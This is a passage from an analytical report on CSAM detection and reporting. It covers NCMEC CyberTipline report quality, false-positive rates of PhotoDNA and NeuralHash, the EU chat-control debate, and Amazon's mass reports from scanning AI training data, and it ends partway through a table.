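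The complaints in this table come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation, Presses Tech* (2026). The improvements, which NCMEC confirmed in August, come from the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main complaints in March 2026 | Improvements by August 2026 |
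|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor reports of enticement and trafficking; duplicates; violent content unrelated to child exploitation | More context for police; a fix for a fault that caused about 3,900 duplicates |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routinely sent unrelated content | Much less unrelated content |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report | Human review before reporting; web addresses of the files |
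| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Too little information in reports about chats | More chat history; evidence that the offender knew the child's age |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Chat logs without accounts or locations; unrelated adult and gory content | Account and location details; less unrelated content |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | Over 90% at first not actionable | Old reports sent again with user details and locations |
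| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Locations in only 4% of reports, down from 35% in 2024 | About 7,000 reports sent again with locations, and about 54,000 more promised |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Victims not identified; few reports of groups that push children to harm themselves | Clearer identification of victims; more staff training |

NCMEC said that police judged over 80% of Snapchat's reports not actionable, but this covers only reports on which police had given feedback. Officers rarely give any, and may be more likely to do so when a report has annoyed them, so the figure may not be representative of all Snapchat's reports.

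The companies' replies, which Grassley released on 1 June, mostly described planned or recent improvements. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire, Prompts Improved Reporting*, Discord said it would combine reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates. TikTok promised several changes within 60 days. It had earlier told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities and couldn't say when it would stop sending irrelevant content.

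NCMEC criticised Meta for failing on 11 occasions to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta (2026) objected that NCMEC had asked it to limit such alerts to the most urgent cases. Meta blamed the violent content on a technical fault in how it grouped files, and said it had fixed the fault.

According to Meta, an error in NCMEC's software also added to the task forces' overload. In September 2025 the two organisations introduced a new category for less serious sexual messages to children, so that these reports would no longer go straight to the task forces. In January 2026 Meta discovered that NCMEC's software was still sending them there. Meta says that fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%.

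Roblox (2026) denied that its reports had significant quality problems. NCMEC had pointed out that the public reported many more cases involving the self-harm groups on Roblox than the company did. Roblox replied that NCMEC had given it only the totals, without the usernames it would need to investigate the cases. It added that an offender may do nothing on Roblox except suggest moving to another app. This breaks Roblox's rules, but the company would probably have no duty to report it.

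Two days after that letter, Roblox's staff spent a day at NCMEC going through old reports together, as Roblox (2026) told Grassley in May. They found that Roblox had labelled as victims some people who were more likely bystanders. They also realised that police could overlook the notes field, which often held the most important context, because it came at the end of the report. Within a month Roblox had changed its reporting threshold to send fewer reports that police couldn't use. It now plans to hold these meetings every six months.

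NCMEC credits Grassley with the improvements, but some of them began before his inquiry. According to the March findings, xAI had already resent its old reports after NCMEC complained to its sister company, X Corp. Meta dates many of its fixes to 2025. The committee's summary lists what the companies changed but doesn't give the share of each company's reports that is now actionable, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement of how much the reports improved.

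### What the totals measure

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. Reports fell by 43% from 2023 to 2024, but child exploitation almost certainly didn't fall by that much.

Most of the drop in 2024 came from a change in counting. That March, Meta began to "bundle" reports, so that many people sharing the same viral image could appear in a single report. Souras told a House subcommittee that the 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million incidents (*Testimony of Yiota Souras*, 2025). Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop, and the remaining 7 million or so is a real fall in the number of incidents companies reported.

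Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, thinks the most probable cause of the remaining fall is end-to-end encryption on Facebook Messenger, which Meta made the default between December 2023 and the summer of 2024. After NCMEC adjusted for bundling, Facebook reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also each sent at least 20% fewer reports, and Souras could not explain why. Facebook's decline nearly equals the total decline, so increases at other companies must have roughly offset these smaller declines.

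The timing supports Souras's explanation, but NCMEC can't check it directly because nobody can count the incidents in messages that Meta can no longer read. Souras concludes that offenders are escaping detection. The numbers are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't show how many of the missing reports would have been about viral images and how many about a child in danger.

The small rise in 2025, of 0.8 million reports, is even less informative. Amazon submitted 1.1 million reports about AI training data and later judged nearly all of them to be false positives. Without them, the total would have fallen slightly.

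New rules have had a large effect on some categories of report. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year in which the REPORT Act required them, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the rise to the Act and says the new figure reflects the problem more realistically. A twelvefold rise in two years mainly shows how much companies had left unreported when reporting was voluntary, though trafficking itself may also have increased.

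Reports of online enticement are harder to interpret.

| Year | Reports of online enticement |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 44,000 |
| 2022 | 80,000 |
| 2023 | 186,000 |
| 2024 | 546,000 |
| 2025 | 1.4 million |

Enticement reports more than quadrupled between 2021 and 2023, before the Act required companies to send them, so the Act can't explain the whole rise. Grossman and colleagues attribute part of the early growth to financial sextortion, in which offenders demand money. Changes in how companies scan and report explain much more of the later growth. Meta says the Act helped cause a surge in its reports, and that an expansion of its scanning on Instagram in 2025 produced many duplicates. NCMEC found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking, roughly four fifths of all reports in those two categories that year. Meta and NCMEC have created a new category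 for less serious messages, which could reduce the enticement count even if offenders' behavior doesn't change.

Better evidence about harm comes from people the Act doesn't cover. In 2025 more than 5,700 victims reported directly to NCMEC, over twice as many as in 2024. The increase could partly reflect greater awareness of the CyberTipline, but it has nothing to do with companies' legal duties or software. NCMEC also knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have taken their own lives after financial sextortion.

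Data on outcomes would be even more useful, but little of it is public. In July 2024 Pfefferkorn was still calling on police to work with outside researchers and to publish how many reports they investigate and how many lead to prosecution.

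## 2021 to 2026: outside tests of scanning accuracy

In 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for known CSAM in photos uploaded from iPhones to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies compared fingerprints on their own servers, but Apple wanted the phone to begin the comparison before the upload, an approach called client-side scanning. The plan never took effect, but outside researchers have since tested Apple's hash and PhotoDNA, and European governments are still arguing about client-side scanning.

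### Apple's plan

As Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe it, the system would have worked like this:

1. For each photo on its way to iCloud, the phone computes a fingerprint of 96 ones and zeros. The software for this, NeuralHash, is a perceptual hash based on a neural network.
2. The system compares the fingerprint with a list from NCMEC and other child-safety organisations.
3. Each match gives Apple one piece of a decryption key. Apple can put the key together only when it has enough pieces, a technique called threshold secret sharing. Until then it can't open any of the matching photos.
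4. Once an account has enough matches, reviewers look at those photos, and Apple may report the user if they confirm them. Apple's engineers said in public talks that the number was about 30.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. At that rate, a service with a billion accounts would wrongly flag one every thousand years on average.

Many of the objections would have applied even if that figure were right. Once phones can compare private files with a list, a government might demand that the list include political images or leaked documents, and nothing in the software would prevent this. Steinebach makes the same point about PhotoDNA, which can match any kind of picture if it is given a different list. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device,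 according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Apple also couldn't keep the software secret, because it would be on every phone. Researchers soon showed that people who have a copy can alter images to cause both missed and false matches.

Apple postponed the plan, then cancelled it in December 2022. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices. Apple updated it around the end of 2023 but hasn't said what it is for.

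### What a threshold of 30 matches does

Requiring several matches is a powerful way to reduce false alarms, provided that the errors are independent. Suppose a user has 20,000 innocent photos and the software wrongly matches one innocent photo in 10,000. The user can then expect two wrong matches. If each photo's error has nothing to do with the others, the chance of exactly *k* wrong matches is close to

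e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ is the average, here 2. Adding up the chances for every *k* at or above the threshold gives the following.

| Matches needed before review | Chance that this innocent user reaches it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in 21,500 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.7 trillion trillion |

So Apple could have kept its promise with a fairly poor hash, but the result is very sensitive to the error rate. If the software wrongly matched one photo in 1,000, the user could expect 20 wrong matches and would have about a 1 in 46 chance of reaching 30.

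Independence matters even more, and the photos in people's collections aren't independent. Parents take 40 pictures of the same child on the same sofa within a minute, and if one happens to resemble a listed image, the others probably do too. Suppose the 20,000 photos are 500 such bursts, each with a one in 10,000 chance of matching as a whole. The average is still two wrong matches per user, but they now come 40 at a time. The chance of reaching 30 wrong matches rises to about 5%, or one innocent user in 20.

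Real bursts wouldn't match so neatly, because people move between shots, so the truth lies between these two extremes. Steinebach found some evidence of clustering when he searched for close fingerprints among 160,000 everyday photos. Apart from two versions of one photo, the closest pair came from a series of shots taken within a short time, and the next closest set showed giraffes moving their heads. He concluded that photos from one series can match each other.

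Apple's plan included reviewers as a further safeguard. They would have seen that the 40 pictures showed a child on a sofa, but by then strangers would have looked at the family's photos.

### Testing NeuralHash and PhotoDNA

At the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published the largest independent test so far. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran PhotoDNA from leaked code. Nobody with access to CSAM had agreed to help by the time they submitted the paper, so they used 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, in which they had found at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates. They chose faces because faces are common both in CSAM and in the photos on people's phones.

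They computed every photo's fingerprint, looked for matches, and judged by eye whether the matching pictures were alike. They counted doubtful cases in the software's favour. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical fingerprints as matches. For PhotoDNA, they used two distance thresholds that Steinebach had recommended, 150 and 175.

| | NeuralHash, identical fingerprints | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
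|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly matched pairs | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Images in those pairs | 24 | 2 | 64 |
| Images hashed before the first wrong match | about 70,000 (2^16.1) | about 131,000 (2^17) | about 25,000 (2^14.6) |
| Similar pictures missed | 64.7% | 24.1% | 17.8% |

NeuralHash did far worse on heavily blurred faces. It wrongly matched 588 images, with the first wrong match appearing after about 3,100 images. Neither tool produced a wrong match on a collection of the same size that contained no people.

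If the 96 digits of a NeuralHash were independent coin tosses, the first chance match would be expected after about 2^48 images, or 281 trillion. It came after 70,000 images because faces are so alike. As with PDQ, some digits were more often 0 or 1, and many pairs of digits also tended to agree or disagree. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who have been in discussions with Microsoft, say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

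### From one wrong match to a rate

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate false-positive rates by dividing the number of images in wrong matches by the number of images in the collection. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, that is 2 out of 202,599, or 0.001%. These rates are easy to misread because each photo in the test could wrongly match any of 202,598 others, whereas a platform compares each upload with a list that may be much longer or shorter. A rate per comparison is easier to apply to a platform.

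A collection of *n* images contains n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so the first 2^17 images make about 8.6 billion pairs. One wrong match among them is a rate of one in 8.6 billion comparisons. Checking a photo against a list of 10 million entries takes 10 million comparisons, so this rate suggests about one wrong match for every 860 photos.

That estimate is too pessimistic because it stops counting at the first error. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared all 20.5 billion pairs in the collection and found no second wrong match at that threshold. A better estimate is one wrong match per 20.5 billion comparisons. For a collection of 10 million, that means one wrong match for every 2,050 photos, which agrees with their own projection of 0.05%. The rate depends heavily on both the threshold and the length of the list.

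| Entries on the list | One wrong match per, at threshold 150 | One wrong match per, at threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5.1 million photos | 160,000 photos |
| 500,000 | 41,000 photos | 1,280 photos |
| 10 million | 2,050 photos | 64 photos |

These numbers depend on three assumptions: that the photos being checked and the images on the list are all like celebrity portraits, mostly taken from the front; that errors grow in proportion to the list; and that companies use one of these two thresholds. The whole column for a threshold of 150 is also based on a single wrong match, so the true rate for 10 million entries could plausibly be anywhere from one in 370 to one in 81,000.

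Ordinary photos almost certainly produce fewer errors than portraits, because PhotoDNA records a pattern of light and dark, which is much the same in any portrait. A service that checks 250 million photos a day at one error per 2,050 would get about 44 million wrong matches a year, more than twice the number of reports Facebook sent in 2023. Reviewers could have discarded tens of millions of wrong matches before sending reports, but a company with that many would more likely have tightened its threshold for a match.

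If the well-known figure of one error in 50 billion is per comparison, the study doesn't refute it. At that rate, a test of 20.5 billion pairs would produce at least one wrong match about a third of the time, so finding one at the stricter threshold is no surprise. At the looser threshold, however, the measured error rate is about 78 times the claimed rate. If the figure is per image, as the wording of the original 2008 requirements implies, it is wrong for portraits by a factor of about 10,000 even with a list of 4,000 entries, and by a factor of 24 million with a list of 10 million. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read it per image and conclude that both tools miss the requirement by many orders of magnitude. This is fair for faces, but some of the rates they compare with the requirement are projections for collections of up to 100 million images, not measurements.

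Steinebach had earlier found no wrong matches at thresholds of 150 to 175. His main test compared each of 600 randomly chosen photos with the other 159,999, about 96 million comparisons, so finding no errors can rule out only error rates above roughly one in 32 million. The later study's results are consistent with this. It made over 200 times as many comparisons, all between faces, and its closest wrong pair was 144 apart. Steinebach warned that his tests were minimal compared with practical use, and that companies might need a lower threshold.

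### Missed copies

The two studies differ much more on recall. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA recognised about 99% of resaved or resized copies at thresholds of 150 to 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that it recognised 76% to 82% of similar pictures at the same thresholds.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a copy. Steinebach used software to compress or resize a photo. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted any two pictures in the collection that looked nearly identical to a person, including versions with different filters and shots in which the pose had barely changed. A second shot of the same moment isn't a copy, so a tool for finding copies hasn't failed if it misses one. But to a child-protection analyst, both shots may be evidence of the same abuse. PhotoDNA is therefore very good at recognising a file that has passed through ordinary services, and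 noticeably worse at recognising a picture that merely looks the same.

NeuralHash missed nearly two thirds of the similar pictures, but Apple also planned to count close fingerprints as matches, which would have reduced the misses and added false alarms. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have made misses more serious. If the software recognised only 35% of listed images, an account would need about 85 of them to reach the threshold on average.

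### Two fathers and their doctors' photos

Matching software looks for copies of known abuse images, so it is far less likely than a classifier to flag a photo that a parent has just taken. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times two cases in which parents' photos were flagged, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite her article as an example of how wrongly flagging a photo can harm people.

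In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom Hill called Mark, photographed his toddler son's infected groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Mark's phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google's process called for a human reviewer to confirm that flagged photos met the legal definition of CSAM. Two days after Mark took the pictures, Google disabled his account and reported him. He lost his e-mail, contacts, years of family photos and his phone number, which Google also provided.

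Mark appealed and explained about the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. A company representative later told Hill that the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photos. Google had also found an older family video in the account that it considered a problem. San Francisco police got warrants for everything in the account, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had trouble reaching Mark, whose phone number and e-mail address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google kept the account closed.

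A father in Houston went through almost the same thing that month, after a paediatrician asked him for photos of his son. He showed the police his messages with the doctor and they cleared him. Google didn't restore his account either.

Human review failed in these cases because nothing in the photos showed that they had been taken for a doctor. The reviewer had only the image the classifier had flagged, a close-up of a child's genitals. A second or third reviewer with the same picture would probably have agreed. The police reached a different conclusion because they had the messages around the photos. Google could have asked the fathers for an explanation before acting, but asking would also warn real offenders, who could then destroy evidence. That risk is a reason to report first and ask later, but not to ignore the answer once the police have finished.

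### What companies and police count as an error

The EU exemption that lets companies scan private messages requires them to report on their errors. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, and similarly low rates for the two years before. Police figures are very different. The Irish police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, that they received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed 852 (20%) as CSAM and found that 471 (11%) were not. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, 48% of which described nothing criminal under German law.

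The figures measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence that the companies are hiding their mistakes. A rate "after appeals" presumably counts the removals that Meta reversed when users complained. It leaves out people who never appealed and people whose appeals failed. If Google counted the same way, its decisions about the two fathers would appear in its statistics as correct.

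The police figures include more than errors by the company's software. The two Irish groups add up to less than a third of the referrals, so the unconfirmed remainder must include much besides innocent pictures. In Germany, a report can be legally irrelevant because the person shown was an adult, the law there doesn't cover the image, or the picture is harmless. Only some of these are software errors.

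*Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026, Internet Policy Review) describes reports that count as correct for the company but unfounded for the authorities. In 2024, specialised prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used innocent people's social media accounts to post abuse material. The software had correctly identified CSAM, but a prosecutor still had to read each case before dropping it, in an office where 13 prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025.

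The figures can diverge widely. Suppose a company reports 1,000 files, of which 900 are CSAM, but 300 of those 900 came from hijacked accounts. The other 100 show adults or harmless scenes, and one of the users reported for them wins an appeal.

| Question | Error rate |
|---|---|
| How often did the company reverse its decision? | 0.1% |
| How often was the file not CSAM? | 10% |
| How often had the account holder done nothing wrong? | 40% |

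All three rates are correct, but none is strictly a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of innocent files the company checked. The second rate is the most useful for judging the software, but to calculate it a company would need feedback that police rarely send. The fathers' cases suggest that companies don't always act on that feedback.

The European Commission, which was responsible for collecting these figures, evaluated how the exemption had worked in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, quotes that report's finding in his *Chat control evaluation report* that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate.

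### The lapse and renewal of the EU exemption

In 2021 the EU introduced a temporary ePrivacy exemption that let companies voluntarily scan for CSAM and grooming while it negotiated a permanent law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption. The European Parliament changed the proposed end date, and on 26 March 2026 it rejected the extension, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*. The exemption lapsed on 3 April.

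The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway, and blamed the EU for an "irresponsible failure". Manaud reports in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* that the Commission wouldn't comment on whether this was legal. It did say that protecting children "should not be subject to autonomous business decisions by companies". A coalition of 247 children's rights organisations called the gap in the law deeply alarming.

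These four companies kept scanning during the lapse, so any change in the number of reports that spring is weak evidence of how many cases police lose when companies stop.

The EU restored the exemption in July. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted its own version of the extension, and at that stage Parliament could reject it only with an absolute majority of all its members. Opponents fell short of that majority, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*. Parliament added an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council adopted the amended version in late July. The exemption now runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

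The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission's May 2022 proposal would have let authorities order services to scan, even where messages were encrypted. Parliament took a much narrower position in 2023, and in November 2025 the Council settled on voluntary scanning. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026), the three institutions held a sixth round of talks on 29 September 2026 but did not agree on private chats.

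The main disagreements are about whom companies may scan and what they may look for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that sets out the positions. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known material, new material and grooming. Some others would allow searches only for known material. Parliament wants searches limited to known material and particular users, with approval in advance. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported that talks were so stuck by late November that there was discussion of going around Parliament's negotiators.

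The three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a document leaked on 1 December shows that the Irish government, which chairs the Council, has since proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could let companies scan messages on the device before they are encrypted, much as Apple had planned (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. If that round fails, the temporary exemption stays in force until 2028.

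### The dispute over proportionality

Under EU law, a measure that restricts privacy must be necessary for its purpose and must not do more harm than good. Supporters of scanning point to the abuse it finds. Victims, parents and undercover officers also bring cases to light, so the Commission overstates the case when it calls proactive scanning "the only way to find out about the abuse", but many children never tell anyone. Over 106,000 reports in one year did describe something criminal, according to the same German figures that critics quote.

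Supporters also argue that scanning is less intrusive than it sounds. A coalition of child-protection groups, quoted in EDRi's *fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023), says that detection technology "doesn't 'read' messages" but compares fingerprints or flags suspected material for people to verify. The argument is good for fingerprint matching, because nobody learns anything about a photo that has no match. It is weaker for grooming detection, because a classifier has to analyse what people wrote, and a reviewer has to read whatever it flags.

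Some of the evidence for scanning has little to do with private messages. Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That shows a serious failure by TikTok, but the videos were probably not in private chats, since outside organisations could find them. The Commission also says that reports of newly created material have risen more than 200-fold in three years and reports of grooming twelvefold. Like the CyberTipline's totals, these figures may partly reflect changes in scanning and the law.

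By 1 December, 594 scientists had signed an open letter against scanning, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They argue that nobody can currently build a reliable detector for new material or grooming with an error rate below a few percent, and that even such a rate would expose the intimate pictures and messages of millions of innocent people, including teenagers who send each other sexual pictures. Leblanc-Albarel signed the letter and Preneel is its press contact in Belgium, so the letter's remarks on PhotoDNA aren't independent of their study.

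The scientists' conclusion holds at the volume of a large messaging service, although the claim about a few percent isn't quite right. A company can lower its false-positive rate as far as it likes by accepting more misses. But even at the 0.5% rate that An, Ryu and colleagues' grooming detector achieved, scanning 100 million innocent conversations would flag about 500,000 of them for someone to read.

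The scientists support Parliament's plan to scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. The higher base rate among suspects' files would greatly reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, supports the same limit on legal grounds, arguing that scanning everyone without suspicion doesn't become lawful because companies do it voluntarily. But the scan itself is often the first sign of a suspect. Under this limit, offenders whom no one has reported would stay unknown, as would their victims.

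Wilde suggests treating detection of known material and detection of new material as separate questions. Testers can measure how often a matching tool is wrong about known material, because they have an "answer sheet". They have none for new material, and she argues that a detector's error rate there can't be known in advance, even in principle. She would therefore write separate rules for the two and require a credible testing plan before anyone deploys a detector for new material. As an example of the risk, she reports that research classifiers at the North Rhine-Westphalia prosecutors' office wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of innocent files, sometimes pictures of flowers. Those classifiers were deliberately set to flag files readily, because they searched files that police had already seized.

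Her argument goes a little too far. An organisation that may lawfully hold CSAM can test a classifier on confirmed images it wasn't trained on, though this can't measure how well it handles kinds of image that don't exist yet. Once the classifier is running, reviewers can also count how many of its flags are wrong. Still, the requirement for a testing plan would be useful for matching tools too, because companies scanned with PhotoDNA for more than a decade before outsiders measured its errors.

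## 2023 to 2026: generated images and the scanning of training data

Most CyberTipline reports come from matching files against lists of known files. Image generators weaken this method because they make a new picture for every request, and a new picture isn't on any list. Matching still finds known images that users upload to AI tools.

Generated images also make it harder for police to find children in danger. A picture may show a child who doesn't exist, a victim police rescued years ago, or a child who is in danger now. Kale and colleagues point out that when an offender uses AI to edit part of an old image, investigators may struggle to tell which of these they are looking at.

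How fast generated material is growing depends on what is counted. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) says that IWF acted on 426 reports of generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, but that the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. Each report is a web page, which may hold one file or hundreds. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives a total of 3,443 generated videos for 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that IWF found 13 in 2024. IWF found more generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

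### Classifiers for files on no list

A company needs a classifier to find such files with software, but most developers are not allowed to hold the images needed to train one. Kale and colleagues describe two partial solutions. A hotline can give a developer limited, secure access to its collection. In certain cases, a company may also convert CSAM found on its own service into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and train on those instead of the pictures.

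When a Thorn classifier performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for an organisation that is legally allowed to view the images to tell them what went wrong. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) quotes David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, as saying that depending on outside partners "limits the velocity" of the work.

Published error rates are scarce. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment reports that, at one setting, 99.9% of the files Thorn's classifier flagged were CSAM, and that it found 80% of the CSAM in the test data. The 99.9% figure depends on how much of the test data was CSAM. If half of it was, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the other files. At that error rate, on a service where one file in 10,000 is CSAM, it would produce 80 correct flags and 800 wrong ones per million files,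 so 9% of its flags would be correct.

Regulators are nevertheless starting to require these tools. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom will make large platforms look for CSAM that nobody has fingerprinted, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

### The search of LAION-5B

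Developers train image generators on enormous collections of pictures from the web, and some of those pictures are CSAM. The first widely known evidence came in December 2023 from David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. He searched LAION-5B, a public dataset that a German nonprofit had released the year before. It contains about 5.8 billion web links to images, with captions, but not the images themselves. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator.

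Thiel couldn't lawfully browse for CSAM, so he left the viewing to others:

1. LAION had already scored each entry for how likely the picture was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. Thiel used the scores to narrow the search to the most suspicious entries.
2. He sent those links to a PhotoDNA service, which compared the pictures with known material.
3. He looked for other entries whose embeddings were close to those of the matches, and used a classifier to find material on no list.
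4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view CSAM, checked suspected files.

He found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true share was probably higher, because he searched only part of the dataset and many links no longer worked.

LAION took the dataset offline at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version without 2,236 links that had matched lists from its child-protection partners. Models already trained on the old version stayed in circulation. The only sure remedy is to retrain a model from scratch, which Kale and colleagues note can be prohibitively expensive.

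### Amazon's 1.1 million matches

Large developers now search their training data before they use it. Amazon's search produced the largest documented failure of automated reporting in this field.

Amazon compared public web data with fingerprints of known CSAM, removed every match and reported it to NCMEC through an account called Amazon AI Services. The account sent 30,759 reports in 2024 and 1,098,047 in 2025. Bloomberg revealed in January 2026 that the reports came from this scanning. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, also carried the article, as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*. The reports didn't show where on the web Amazon had found the files, and Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said, "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports."

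An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company used "an over-inclusive threshold" and that this produced many false positives. NCMEC said it learned this only that week. It would have had difficulty discovering this on its own, because the reports contained neither the files nor their fingerprints.

Amazon (2026) gave the full result in a 22 April letter to Senator Grassley, whose inquiry had criticised the reports. After human review, the company confirmed 4,376 of the files as CSAM and withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. Precision was 0.4%, or 250 wrong flags for each correct one.

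The false-positive rate depends on how many files Amazon scanned, and Amazon says only "billions".

| If Amazon scanned | It wrongly flagged one innocent file in | It confirmed one file as CSAM in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion files | 1,800 | 457,000 |
| 5 billion files | 4,600 | 1.1 million |
| 10 billion files | 9,100 | 2.3 million |

Amazon wrongly flagged one file in 1,800, a high rate given how rare the target was. For half of its flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have had to be 250 times lower, regardless of how many files it scanned. Amazon's rate is unsurprising for a loose threshold. Based on Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's test, PhotoDNA would wrongly match about one portrait in 2,050 at a similar scale, with a list of 10 million entries. Amazon hasn't said which fingerprint, threshold or list it used.

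None of this shows the search's recall, because Amazon has published no check of the files it kept. Amazon could get some idea of how many copies it missed from the matches it has already reviewed. If confirmed files were still common near the matching threshold, the search probably missed many more, whereas few copies probably lie beyond the threshold if nearly all the confirmed files were very close to a listed image.

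The loose threshold made sense for cleaning the data, because a developer with billions of pictures loses almost nothing by deleting a million innocent ones. The mistake was to use the same threshold for reporting, where each error takes up someone else's time. Amazon could have deleted every match and reported only those that a person had confirmed. At 20 seconds a file, reviewing all 1.1 million would take about 6,100 hours, or a year's work for three people. Reviewers already verify matches for Amazon's photo storage service, which reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

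Training data has no user behind it, so the most useful thing a developer can report is the file's web address, which lets NCMEC try to get the file taken down. In January Amazon's spokesperson said the company didn't have the data for an actionable report. By April it had supplied addresses for the confirmed files "where available". Amazon says it has since reduced the false-positive rate substantially, but gives no figure.

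Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too had scanned training data and reported possible CSAM. Meta said it searches for such material but did not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it also searches for it and had reported none.

### One box for several kinds of report

The CyberTipline form has a box labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical instructions, it marks a file believed to be AI-generated, but companies also tick it when a user types a prompt asking for CSAM or uploads a known image to an AI tool, and when they find known images in training data. The totals for reports with this box ticked don't separate these cases.

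In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline said that AI-generated images were "flooding the Internet". Senators introducing a bill on training data then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". Even Kale and colleagues, in a 2026 conference paper, describe more than 440,000 reports from those six months as reports of "AI-generated material".

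After Bloomberg's article, Pfefferkorn objected in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports had nothing to do with AI-generated CSAM. Amazon had said that none of its reports concerned generated material. She blamed Amazon for not explaining what it was sending. She also blamed NCMEC, which had known for a year that companies used the box in different ways and had left the misreading uncorrected for six months.

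She wrote in her letter that every Amazon report was a match to known CSAM of real victims, and added a day later that many might be false positives. Amazon's April figures show that 99.6% were. Her main point still holds, and the public error was larger than she knew, because people mistook a count of mostly innocent web pictures for a count of AI-generated abuse images.

Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace the single box with more precise options. NCMEC replied that it was early in a multi-year project to allow clearer reporting, but that companies would still decide what to tell it. More precise options would have prevented the misreading in the press, but NCMEC would have needed a file or a fingerprint in the report to notice that the matches were wrong.

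### What the other reports were about

In May 2026, NCMEC's statistics page *Generative AI (GAI)* still counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, including Amazon's. By August, NCMEC had removed Amazon's reports and gave a total of more than 400,000.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
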